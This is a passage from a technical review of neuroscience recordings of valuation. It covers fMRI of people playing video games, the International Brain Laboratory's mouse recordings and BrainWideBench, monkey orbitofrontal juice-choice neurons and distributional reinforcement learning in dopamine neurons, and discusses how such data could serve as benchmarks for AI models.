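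They suggest three changes for future recordings. Players could replay a level several times after mastering it, or watch a recording of their own game. Designers could also put long corridors, where everyone has to make the same moves, between the points where players must choose. These changes would help, but they would yield a ceiling mainly for the parts of play that involve the least valuation, because someone who has mastered a level gets few surprises, someone watching a recording has nothing to decide, and a corridor offers no real choice.

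In free play, changes in value also coincide with changes in what the player sees and does. Suppose a Zelda player puts her chance of winning at 0.5 and picks up the key, which raises it to 0.7. With γ at 1 and no immediate points, her prediction error is 0.2. At the same moment, the key disappears from the grid, and she turns towards the door and presses a different button. Brain images taken every two seconds can't separate these events, and more play doesn't help because they occur together every time. With gambles, an experimenter can raise the stake without changing the rest of the screen.

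It is also unclear where the figures of 0.5 and 0.7 should come from. Researchers can infer much less about value from a player moving left than from someone accepting or rejecting a gamble, because the move could serve several plans. They can take the values from EMPA or DDQN, but then the target already contains the assumptions of one of the models under test.

In both brain comparisons, the AI models processed positions a human player had reached and did not choose any actions. If they had chosen, their games would no longer have matched the brain recordings, a problem that also arises in simpler learning tasks.

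### Other recordings of people playing

Two other studies used deep Q-networks to study people playing games in the scanner. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) scanned people who freely played three Atari games and used the intermediate layers of a network trained on the same games to predict their behavior and brain activity. The layers matched activity in the dorsal visual pathway and the posterior parietal cortex, which are on the route from seeing to acting. In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) built encoding models for arcade games from three deep Q-networks.

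In his doctoral thesis, Cross connects this work to theories of value. A common theory is that people judge a simple option by adding up its attributes, such as the sugar and fat in a snack. A deep Q-network can be seen as extending this to a screen full of moving objects, since its layers extract many features that together determine an action's value. This could plausibly be how the brain computes value from a complex scene, but the regions that best matched the network are expected to represent the features, so the match doesn't show where the brain represents the resulting value.

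The Courtois NeuroMod project, which also produced the photograph dataset described at the start, has the longest gameplay recordings per person. Five people each played Super Mario Bros. in the scanner for about 15 hours, roughly 75 hours in total. The 32 people in the dataset of Tomov and colleagues played for about 29 hours in total. NeuroMod has also recorded people playing Shinobi III, another platform game.

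| Dataset | People | Games | Play in the scanner per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | 32 | Six grid games with unknown rules | 54 minutes |
| Courtois NeuroMod, Mario | 5 | 22 levels of Super Mario Bros. | About 15 hours |

More hours of scanning have not made it easier to tell models apart. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* used the Mario scans to compare small networks of the same design. One had learned to play for reward, others to imitate the players' button presses, and another to reproduce the output of an image-recognition network. The reward-trained network predicted brain activity best, but the differences were less than one percentage point of variance explained, and an untrained network came close. All the networks' predictions were much worse on two levels left out of training.

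A probable reason is that the same few figures appear on every level of Mario, so even random features of the image can reveal that he is jumping. One of the study's reviewers asked whether the similar scores meant that the networks had similar representations or only that regressions with so many weights can fit almost anything. The maps of well-predicted brain regions were nearly identical for all the networks, with an average correlation of 0.97 within the same person, so it is hard to argue that any one network has a specific resemblance to the brain.

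The Mario recordings have one practical advantage for a future benchmark. Because the game is deterministic, researchers can rebuild every frame from the saved button presses and feed any new model exactly what a player saw. The study's brain atlas included the basal ganglia, which contain the striatum, but its regional results covered only large cortical networks and visual areas. Researchers could, without any new scanning, test the same AI models against activity in the ventral striatum around the moments when a player loses a life.

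## The brain-wide mouse recordings and BrainWideBench

Human fMRI averages over many neurons and several seconds, but researchers can record single neurons in mice with millisecond precision. The International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, has recorded neurons this way across most of the mouse brain during one decision-making task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the recordings. Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice and recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. Each probe is a thin strip of electrodes that passes through several regions.

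The neuron count is somewhat inflated because it includes signals that mix several neurons. Only 75,708 passed the checks for a well-isolated single neuron, about 108 per probe. The recorded areas include the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum. Some probes also reached regions that contain dopamine neurons or similar cells, but Meshulam and colleagues did not try to identify which neurons release which chemical.

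The brain-wide mouse recordings are the strongest evidence so far that many laboratories can pool data on decisions. In September 2026 they became the basis of a benchmark, BrainWideBench, but it cannot score AI models on valuation.

### A trial with the steering wheel

A mouse sits with its head fixed and its front paws on a small Lego wheel. After it has held the wheel still for about half a second, a striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen. The mouse has 60 seconds to turn the wheel and bring the pattern to the centre. If it succeeds, it gets 3 microlitres of water. If it turns the wheel the wrong way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait two seconds.

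The pattern has one of five contrasts. At the lowest, 0%, the screen shows no pattern, but one side still counts as correct. For the first 90 trials, both sides are equally likely to be correct. After that, the trials come in blocks of 20 to 100 in which one side is correct 80% of the time, with no signal to the mouse when a new block starts. A mouse that has noticed which side is more likely to be correct can therefore do better than chance even when the screen is blank.

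The mice did notice, and were right on 58.7% of the blank trials and 81.4% of all trials. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) compares them with an ideal observer that estimates the odds as well as the trial history allows, then picks each side with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being correct. That observer would get 61.1% of the blank trials right and recover from a change of block about twice as fast as the mice did.

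### How widely choice, reward and expectation appear

In the tenth of a second before a mouse began to turn the wheel, 4% of neurons fired differently depending on the direction of the turn. Meshulam and colleagues found the strongest of these signals in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the cerebellum, and weaker ones across much of the cortex. Only 0.5% of neurons fired differently depending on whether a pattern was on the left or the right.

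Reward signals were even more widespread. Using neural activity from the first 200 milliseconds after the outcome, Meshulam and colleagues could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials in nearly every brain region, and almost perfectly in many of them.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that movement probably contributes more to these brain-wide responses than the reward itself, which makes the responses weak evidence for a value signal that reaches the whole brain. The mice licked when water arrived, and after a reward many regions oscillated together about ten times a second, in time with the licking. The mice could also hear the click of the water valve and the noise that followed an error. To separate the effects of movement and reward, Meshulam and colleagues propose either stimulating the dopamine system directly, so that the mouse gets a reward without licking, or comparing the same licking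 movements before and after the mouse has drunk its fill.

The effects on single neurons were also small. A correct outcome explained more of their activity than any other trial event, but on average it accounted for only about 0.9% of a neuron's variance. Most of the neurons' activity had no clear relation to the task.

Findling and colleagues could decode the mouse's expectation about the next trial from activity before the pattern appeared in 73 of 242 regions, or 30%. This count is not corrected for the number of regions tested, and about 12 would have passed by chance. When they added data from a second recording method and applied a strict correction, 58 regions remained. Regions that carried the expectation ranged from the primary visual cortex to the orbitofrontal cortex, where 160 neurons in one session accounted for 28% of the variance in the expectation. On blank trials, mice were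 more likely to turn towards the side that the decoded expectation favored.

This result is more relevant to valuation than the response to water is, because the side more likely to be correct is also more likely to be rewarded, and the mice were neither licking for water nor turning the wheel much at the time.

### How the laboratories produced comparable data

The consortium first had to get mice to behave alike in different laboratories, which its founders expected to be difficult. Every laboratory built the same apparatus from a shared parts list and bought the same strain of mouse. Software ran the training. It started with easy patterns, added fainter ones once a mouse met fixed criteria, and gradually reduced the reward from 3 to 1.5 microlitres to get more trials from each session.

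*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) reports training results from the first seven laboratories. Of 206 mice, 140 mastered the version without blocks and 98 mastered the full task. Mastering the version without blocks took between 3 and 59 days, and the time differed between laboratories. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* suggests that differences in how people handled the mice may be one reason, since the protocol did not standardize handling.

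Once the mice had learned the task, however, the differences between laboratories largely disappeared. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a mouse's laboratory from the mouse's accuracy, sensitivity to contrast and bias towards one side, and it did no better than chance. To check that the classifier could work, they added the laboratory's time zone to its inputs, and it then beat chance.

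Recording from the brain was harder to standardize. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, compared 121 recordings from ten laboratories that had all aimed at the same spot. On average, the probe entered the brain about 0.36 millimetres from the planned point, which is enough to miss a small region. No laboratory was systematically worse than the others.

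The consortium addressed this by measuring where each probe had gone instead of relying on its planned position. The laboratories sent the brains to a single centre in London, which imaged them in thin slices. Researchers then traced the probe tracks and matched every recording site to a common atlas. The same software separated the signals of individual neurons in all the raw recordings. Banga and colleagues added ten quality criteria that any laboratory can use, covering both whole recordings and single neurons.

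After these checks, the laboratories got similar results for basic properties such as the number of neurons per probe and how fast they fired. But in some regions, the proportion of neurons that responded to a single feature of the task, such as the choice, still varied between laboratories. This was partly because the probes had landed in different places and partly because tests on single neurons have little statistical power. The same problems could affect research on value-coding neurons, where the main result is often a proportion of this kind.

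Even so, the consortium avoided much of the trouble that the 70 teams had with the mixed-gambles scans. The International Brain Laboratory's *Data Release* explains how to download recordings in which the consortium has already separated the neurons, checked them and assigned each to a region, so two laboratories that use these recordings at least start with the same processed data.

The consortium reduced behavioral differences between mice by recording only from those that had learned the task and keeping only sessions with at least 90% correct answers on the clearest patterns. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to study how brain activity relates to things like the rate of reward. That is a reasonable trade-off in research on perception, but research on valuation aims partly to explain individual differences.

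### What BrainWideBench measures

Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026), in *BrainWideBench*, turned the recordings into a benchmark for models that learn from brain activity. Several groups had trained such models on many animals at once, but each had tested its model on different data and tasks, so nobody could tell which approach worked best. BrainWideBench sets aside 126 mice for training and 13 for testing. It has three groups of tasks:

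- **Decoding behavior.** From neural activity, the model predicts whether the trial was rewarded, which side the mouse chose and the contrast of the pattern. It also predicts five continuous measures: licking, whisker movement, wheel speed and the speed of each front paw.
- **Predicting neural activity.** The model fills in the activity of neurons that the researchers have hidden from it, or predicts the next 200 milliseconds.
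- **Identifying regions.** The model works out which of ten large divisions of the brain a neuron belongs to.

For the first two groups, models can adjust to each new mouse using part of its session and are scored on another part. For the third, they get no region labels from the new mice.

The table compares the best model trained on many mice with the best one trained only on the session in question. The first three rows give accuracy, and the rest give the share of variation explained.

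| Task | Trained on many mice | Trained on one session |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded or not | 89.8% | 88.7% |
| Side chosen | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| Contrast of the pattern | 26.7% | 22.4% |
| Licking | 0.678 | 0.559 |
| Whisker movement | 0.384 | 0.389 |
| Activity of hidden neurons | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Next 200 milliseconds | 0.177 | 0.158 |

Training on other mice helped on nearly every task, but often not by much. On each measure of neural activity, the best model trained on many mice did better than the models trained on a single session. Andre and colleagues write this of the many-mouse models in general, but the one that was best at filling in hidden neurons was worse at predicting the next 200 milliseconds of activity than two single-session models.

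No model did well on every task. POYO+, which had the best average rank for decoding behavior, scored at most 0.13 out of 1 for identifying brain regions. NuCLR, which was built to recognise neurons, scored 0.65. A simple classifier that used only the intervals between a neuron's spikes and those of its neighbours scored 0.52, so POYO+ had apparently learned almost nothing about where the recorded neurons were.

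Andre and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between models, because with only 13 test mice, the ranking of similar models can depend on which mice were held out.

The high score for reward also provides little information about value. Even the simplest linear model distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials 81% of the time, and it could have used the click, the noise or the licking to do so.

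### What it would take to score an AI model

BrainWideBench can't be used to test a language model or a game-playing agent, because its models take brain activity as input. Models on Brain-Score take the stimuli instead. A good result on BrainWideBench shows that a model has learned regularities in mouse brain activity, but it isn't evidence about whether a system trained on text or games works anything like a brain.

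Someone could build a benchmark like Brain-Score from the same recordings. They would give a network each trial's pattern and the mouse's earlier choices and outcomes, then fit an encoding model for each neuron. The quality checks and the split into training and test mice already exist.

The main obstacle is that the mice saw only nine different pictures (four visible contrasts on each side and one blank screen). An average session had 645 trials, so each picture appeared about 70 times. Those repeats are excellent for estimating how variable a neuron's responses are, but nine pictures, like the five cues in the ABCD reward task, provide little basis for distinguishing a large network from a simpler model. A short equation that tracks the contrast and the odds of the stimulus appearing on each side might predict the neurons about as well as the network does.

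### A reward that is always the same size

A second problem would remain even if AI models could take part. Every correct answer in the recorded sessions earned the same 3 microlitres of water. If p is the mouse's estimate of the chance that left is correct, the expected reward for each choice, in microlitres, is

left: 3p, right: 3(1 − p).

A mouse that is 80% confident that left is correct expects 2.4 microlitres of reward from turning to the left and 0.6 from turning to the right. A neuron whose firing follows the expected reward from turning to the left will also follow the mouse's confidence that left is correct, because the expected reward in microlitres is always three times that confidence. No analysis of these trials can distinguish the two, however many neurons it uses.

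The same is true of the reward prediction error. If the mouse chooses left and gets water, the error is 3 − 3p microlitres, which is 0.15 if the mouse was 95% sure and 1.5 if it was guessing. It would be worth searching the recordings for neurons that follow this error, but researchers would again be measuring how surprised the mouse was to be right.

Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the task as a test of both perceptual and value-based decisions, because choosing a side has a higher expected value in blocks where the pattern is more likely to appear there. The expected value does change, and many experiments on value also change only the probability of a reward. But in those experiments the animal usually has to learn what an option is worth, whereas in this task it mostly has to work out where the pattern is. When the pattern was clear, the blocks hardly affected the mice's choices.

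Thirst changes how much the water is worth to a mouse. Towards the end of a session the mice became slower and less accurate, perhaps because they had drunk enough. But probes also shift slightly over a session, and Meshulam and colleagues had to use statistical controls to stop such slow drifts from producing false correlations. A gradual fall in thirst would be difficult to separate from these drifts.

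The consortium's founders had planned a task better suited to studying value. In *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) proposed blocks of trials in which a correct choice on one side gave a larger reward. The final task instead uses blocks in which one side is more likely to be correct. Suppose the reward is 6 microlitres for a correct left choice and 2 for a correct right choice, and the pattern is so faint that left has only a 30% chance of being correct. The expected reward is 1.8 microlitres for left and 1.4 for right, so the mouse should choose left even though it believes right is probably correct. The final task has no trials like this, which would separate value from confidence.

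### The same methods with a different task

Much of what the consortium built would work for a task about value, because the probes, brain imaging, software and database don't depend on what the mouse is deciding. The apparatus would need few changes. Training already varied the amount of water. It also varied effort, since a mouse has to turn the wheel about 9 millimetres to centre the pattern at the final setting, but only half as far at the easier setting used early in training. Adding delays would mean changing the software, and a second kind of drink would presumably need a second tube.

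Three amounts, two drinks, three delays and two levels of effort make 36 kinds of offer, and a session of 645 trials would be long enough to present each kind about 18 times. This would give a network far more than nine inputs, and researchers could test whether a neuron that responds more strongly to larger amounts of water also responds more strongly to shorter delays.

The training criteria would be harder to adapt. The consortium could require 90% correct answers because every pattern has a correct side, but a choice between a little juice now and more water later has no correct answer. Training for such choices could still require mice to take the larger of two amounts when everything else is equal, and to be reasonably consistent in their other choices.

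In a value task, agreement between laboratories would also depend more on how thirsty the mice are. Mice in a laboratory that restricts water more tightly will be thirstier and will value a drop of water more. In the existing task, this would mostly affect how many trials a mouse completes, but in a value task it could change the choices themselves. Laboratories would therefore have to match the animals' thirst as carefully as they matched the equipment. Any differences between mice that remained after that would be worth keeping in the data.

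Licking would still be a problem, since a larger drop takes more licks to drink. Researchers could reduce the problem by scoring models on activity between the offer and the delivery of the reward, although mice often start licking before the reward arrives.

### Open recordings of foraging mice

Other groups already record from mice in tasks where the value of an option changes. Most of these experiments involve foraging, in which an animal must decide where to look for food or water and when to move on.

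The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics in Seattle is probably the closest to having the consortium's methods and a task of this kind in one place. It says it runs a standardized virtual-reality system on which mice can do several tasks. One of its main tasks is dynamic foraging, in which a mouse typically chooses between two water spouts whose chances of giving water change over time. The institute chose tasks that researchers can describe with mathematical models, according to its *Dynamic Foraging* project page. *Running a Dynamic Foraging Behavior Task in Mice* (Hilton-VanOsdall, 2025) provides the protocol, so other laboratories can copy the task. It is less clear whether the brain recordings are public.

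Dynamic foraging would fix part of the problem with the steering-wheel task. No pattern indicates which spout will give a drop, so the mouse's choices depend on what it has learned about each spout. But if the drops are always the same size, a spout's value still depends only on its probability of giving one.

The institute has also made brain-wide recordings of mice that switch between responding to sounds and responding to pictures, depending on which currently earns a reward. The same picture can be worth responding to in one part of the session and not in another, which helps separate its value from its appearance. The institute's *Upcoming Events & Workshops* page advertises an event where outside researchers can work with these data.

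A third set of recordings from the Allen Institute is fully open but less suitable, partly because the task is perceptual. It contains 54,039 units from 54 mice that watched for changes in a series of images. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* used the set to study responses to reward, but analysed recordings only from visual areas. The paper also describes a control that could be reused in a valuation dataset, in which the mice saw the same sequence of images again after the task, with no reward to earn.

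In patch foraging, a mouse collects rewards from a place that gradually runs out and has to decide when to leave. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* reports recordings from part of the striatum in ten mice doing this task. The activity seemed to track how long a mouse intended to wait after its last reward, and the study suggests that this part of the striatum helps weigh an outcome's value against the time it takes to get it. It is unclear whether the recordings are openly available.

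The best public candidate may be the dataset behind *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions* by Bukwich and Campbell (2025). They recorded from the frontal cortex with the same type of probe as the consortium while mice foraged in virtual patches of differing value. The mice's behavior varied systematically with patch value, and models in which rewards and elapsed time have opposite effects on the decision to leave could explain when they left. These models also include a slowly changing hidden state, which could be something like patience or thirst. Rewards arrive while the mouse waits in a patch, so a researcher could give an AI model the same sequence of rewards and compare its activity with the mouse's brain activity up to the moment the mouse leaves.

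## Single-neuron recordings of value in monkeys and rodents

Every reward in the steering-wheel task was the same drop of water, so researchers can't use the recordings to separate how much the mouse valued the water from how sure it was of getting it. Earlier monkey experiments solved this problem by offering different juices in different amounts. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons while monkeys chose between these offers, and laboratories still build on their design.

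### An exchange rate between two juices

On each trial, the monkey sees an offer of each juice and moves its eyes to the one it wants. For example, a monkey that prefers juice A to juice B might usually take one drop of A over two of B, but four drops of B over one of A. If it splits its choices evenly between one drop of A and three of B, then one drop of A is worth three of B to that monkey.

The researchers plot how often the monkey picks B against the ratio of the two amounts, fit an S-shaped curve and find the ratio at which the curve crosses 50%. In one session of the original experiment, that ratio was 4.1. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that the method assumes value rises in proportion to amount. If a monkey enjoyed its third drop less than its first, two drops of A might not be worth exactly six of B, even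 if one drop of A were worth three of B.

With an exchange rate of three, a researcher can express every offer in drops of B:

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the A offer | Value of the B offer | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 4 of B | A | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neuron in the orbitofrontal cortex. The firing of an offer value neuron varies with the value of one of the two juices on offer, regardless of which one the monkey picks. The firing of a chosen value neuron varies with the value of the juice the monkey picks, and that of a chosen juice neuron depends only on which juice it picks. These three variables explained the neurons' activity better than many others, including the total value of both offers and the difference between them.

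The chosen value neurons are the most persuasive evidence. An offer value neuron could be following the amount of one juice, because the value of the A offer within a session is always three times the number of drops of A. A chosen value neuron should fire equally in the second and third rows of the table, although the monkey drinks six drops of B in one case and two drops of A in the other. Those outcomes are equal in value only because of the exchange rate between the juices.

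The neurons' firing also didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it. This would help separate value from movement, which is a problem in the human two-step scans, where the language model matched the motor cortex best.

Other laboratories have extended the result to different trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe experiments in which orbitofrontal neurons combined the amount of juice with its probability, its delay or the effort needed to get it. In another experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons' activity varied with the combined value of the juice and the picture. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes 786 neurons from two monkeys (367 from one and 419 from the other). The activity of some neurons varied with the value of a particular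 juice, and that of others with the value of the high-cost or the low-cost option, regardless of which juice it was.

The evidence from rodents is less consistent. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that separate groups of neurons in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex tracked the amount of food and the delay, and that the neurons were sensitive to location. They suggest that differences in anatomy or tasks could explain this. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* has since applied the juice-choice approach to mice, allowing a closer comparison with monkeys.

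### Dopamine neurons and an algorithm from AI

Recordings of dopamine neurons are the best precedent for testing an idea from AI with brain data. In the learning rule described at the start, a chooser has one expectation of reward, so every dopamine neuron should signal the same prediction error. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested an alternative called distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns many expectations at once, some optimistic and some pessimistic. This can at least double the performance of AI systems.

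The algorithm needs only a small change to the learning rule. Each expectation Vᵢ has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ > 0, and Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ otherwise.

Suppose a cue leads to ten drops of juice half the time and nothing the other half. An expectation V settles where upward corrections, with learning rate α⁺, balance downward corrections, with learning rate α⁻. This happens when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). With equal learning rates, V is 5, the average reward. If α⁺ is four times α⁻, V is 8, and if α⁻ is four times α⁺, V is 2. If five drops then arrive, the pessimistic expectation of 2 produces an error of +3 and the optimistic expectation of 8 produces an error of −3. A large set of such expectations describes the whole range of likely rewards, not just their average.

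Dabney and colleagues checked this against recordings that a Harvard laboratory had made earlier. In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. The recordings cover 40 dopamine neurons from five mice. When 5 microlitres arrived, 13 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Each neuron's reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from negative to positive, was fairly stable, with estimates from two random halves of the trials correlating at 0.58.

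The second task used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons from five other mice, ten had a response to the 50% smell that was significantly closer to their response to the 90% smell (optimistic), and nine had one that was significantly closer to their response to the 10% smell (pessimistic).

The theory also predicts that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should have higher reversal points, and they did. Dabney and colleagues used the reversal points and slopes to reconstruct the distribution of water amounts, and recovered several of its peaks.

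These results come from only 40 neurons, 16 of them from one mouse, and some neurons had only seven trials with a given amount of water. That was enough data to test a precise prediction, but too little to fit a language model's features.

Dabney and colleagues considered other explanations for the differences between neurons. The Harvard laboratory had recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, so a mouse might have expected more on some days. But the mice's licking did not explain the differences, and four neurons recorded at the same time also differed. The neurons might also all reflect the same expectation and differ only in how steeply they respond. In simulations, this could produce apparent differences in reversal points, but not their correlation with the slopes. Fitting straight lines to curved responses could create that correlation by accident, but it remained when Dabney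 and colleagues repeated the analysis with curves.

The mice had already learned the tasks, so Dabney and colleagues inferred the neurons' different learning rates from their firing without observing any learning. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later addressed this weakness with recordings from the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Neurons there also encoded different reward expectations, and they differed in how quickly those expectations changed after good and bad surprises. It is less clear how animals use this information when they choose. Some researchers also dispute the prediction-error account, and argue that dopamine helps animals learn which earlier events caused a reward.

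### The two-step task in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys doing the two-step task could fix some of the problems with the human scans. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and two parts of the upper striatum, the caudate and the putamen. As in the human version, each first choice usually led to one pair of options and occasionally to the other. Each final option gave a high, medium or low reward, which stayed the same for five to nine trials before it could change.

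Monkeys chose by moving a joystick, and the direction for each option changed at random between trials. A model could therefore predict which option a monkey would pick without predicting its movement. In the human scans, the choice and the movement were hard to tell apart.

The anterior cingulate cortex had the strongest signals related to planning. It was also the only one of the four regions to represent both values derived from planning and values learned from reward alone. After a rare transition, neurons in the caudate switched their value estimates to match where the monkey had ended up. Neurons in both parts of the striatum responded to the final reward much as dopamine neurons respond to a prediction error.

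In all four regions, neurons tended to respond to a common transition as they did to a high reward, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.51. A reviewer suspected an artefact, because monkeys who choose well will usually get more reward after common transitions. Miranda and colleagues agreed that the task creates this link. They repeated the test, comparing the result with data in which the recordings were shifted in time relative to the trials, which preserves correlations within the task. The result was still significant. The same control would be useful when testing AI models on almost any of the recordings covered so far.

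The main difficulty in comparing planning in people and monkeys is that the monkeys had practised extensively before the recordings began. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have shifted both the monkeys' behavior and their striatal signals towards planning. The four recorded regions also exclude the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, so a model could match these neurons well without being tested on the main valuation regions.

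### Does the brain compute value at all?

These studies mostly assume that the brain has a value signal. Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt this in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers, but argue that it doesn't normally make choices by doing so.

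Many choices don't require working out what each option is worth. For example, someone who is very thirsty may take an orange over a car, and someone who has to travel will take the car. People can also compare gambles one feature at a time and stop as soon as one feature is enough to decide. Hayden and Niv report that this rule reproduces many well-known patterns in risky choice, including some that prospect theory was designed to explain.

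The same could be true of the juice task. A monkey that follows the rule "take A unless there is more than three times as much B" will behave as though A were worth three of B, even if nothing in its brain represents that value. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the geometry but doesn't need to know it.

Their second argument concerns measurement. Researchers infer value from choices, but choices also reflect attention and habits such as repeating the last action, and different ways of asking for a preference give different answers. Researchers could fit every choice by letting an option's value change with recent events, but value would then add nothing to what those events already explain. The neural evidence has a similar problem, because attention, vigor and planned actions also tend to vary with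 value. Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain often learns directly what to do in each situation, as some reinforcement-learning algorithms do without ever calculating a value.

Three main lines of evidence support researchers who record value signals, and some of it is older than this critique. First, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether the signals depend on what else is on offer and found that a neuron that tracks the value of apple juice does so in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Choices based on such signals have to be consistent, so an animal that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C.

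The second comes from brain damage. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which patients with orbitofrontal damage broke this rule of consistency more often than healthy people when choosing between foods. Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex also tend to keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys disrupted the comparison between offers without changing the value of either offer.

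The damage and stimulation studies are good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to choice, but weaker evidence that it represents value on a common scale, since damage to a region that compared options directly, without such a scale, could also make choices inconsistent. The causal evidence is also mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from silencing the medial part of the region in rats. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly.

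Zhou and colleagues favor a different theory, in which the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task. Suppose choosing object A brings a reward and choosing object B doesn't, and then the two swap without warning. An animal that represents these as separate situations can switch quickly, while one that doesn't has to slowly relearn the value of both objects. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews the evidence for this theory, including neurons that signal which rule currently applies. He also reports, as a problem for the theory, that monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed normally on a task that required them to track an unmarked change in strategy.

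According to Barack, Padoa-Schioppa responds to some of the evidence from learning by arguing that value in choice differs from value in learning, and that the monkeys in his experiments were no longer learning. This is a reasonable defense of the juice results, but it makes them less useful for understanding how an animal comes to want something. Barack describes the debate as ongoing. A partial compromise is that the region sets or updates the value attached to each situation.

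### What the dispute means for a benchmark

Researchers could score AI models on these recordings without settling the dispute, because an encoding model predicts a neuron's firing, not the value that firing may represent. The dispute still matters for choosing which neurons to include and for interpreting the scores.

If Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues are right, it would make sense to score models mainly on offer value and chosen value neurons. A network that predicted the same neurons across changes in juice, delay and effort might well have something like a common scale. If Hayden and Niv are right, the network might instead be matching attention or a learned rule for action, and selecting neurons because they correlate with value would build the disputed assumption into the test. If the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents task structure, a language model could score well by tracking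 which task it was in, even if it preferred no outcome.

A benchmark could cover all three possibilities by keeping every recorded neuron and publishing the scores of three simple baselines, which would use the exchange rate, a rule for choosing without values, and only the current state of the task, respectively. It would be more accurate to call this a benchmark of choice than of value, at least until the first baseline clearly beat the other two.

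It should also test whether a single set of values can describe the choices. If one drop of A is worth three of B, and one drop of B is worth two of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C. If direct choices between A and C showed that one drop of A was worth only two of C, the value label would be wrong for that animal. The same check would work for an AI model's choices.

### Recordings from surgical patients

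Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some patients agree to do experiments while the electrodes are in place. Barack notes that human recordings have revealed a similar range of signals related to choices and outcomes. Not all of these recordings isolate single neurons, because many electrodes pick up the combined activity of large groups of cells. Surgeons choose the electrode locations for clinical reasons, so they may not be in a valuation region, and patients can't usually do thousands of trials. But these recordings have a clear advantage over the animal data, because a patient and a language model can read the same description of an offer.

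### Archives and pooling

Dabney and colleagues list their neuronal data and analysis code on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. It is unclear whether the original juice-choice recordings or the monkey two-step recordings are also publicly available. Many newer recordings use a common file format, Neurodata Without Borders, but the 2006 experiment predates it.

Converting the files to Brain-Score's format probably wouldn't be the main difficulty. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) arranged each session's recordings by trial, neuron and time, with 12 time bins of 50 milliseconds. Brain-Score uses essentially the same three-dimensional array.

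The tasks are harder to combine:

| Recordings | Animals | Neurons | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padoa-Schioppa and Assad | Monkeys | 931 | Choose between two juices in varying amounts |
| Juice choice with action costs | 2 monkeys | 786 | The same, with an easier and a harder option |
| Rouse and colleagues | 2 monkeys | About 28 per session, 23 sessions | Choose between two pictures worth 1 to 5 drops |
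| Dabney and colleagues, amounts | 5 mice | 40 | Receive one of seven amounts of water |
| Dabney and colleagues, probabilities | 5 mice | 31 | Smell a cue for the chance of water |

The mice in the last two rows had no choice to make, so their data can't be pooled with the monkeys' to study how animals choose. The first three tasks are more alike, but in the first the monkey sees the type and amount of juice, while in the third it has to remember what each picture is worth.

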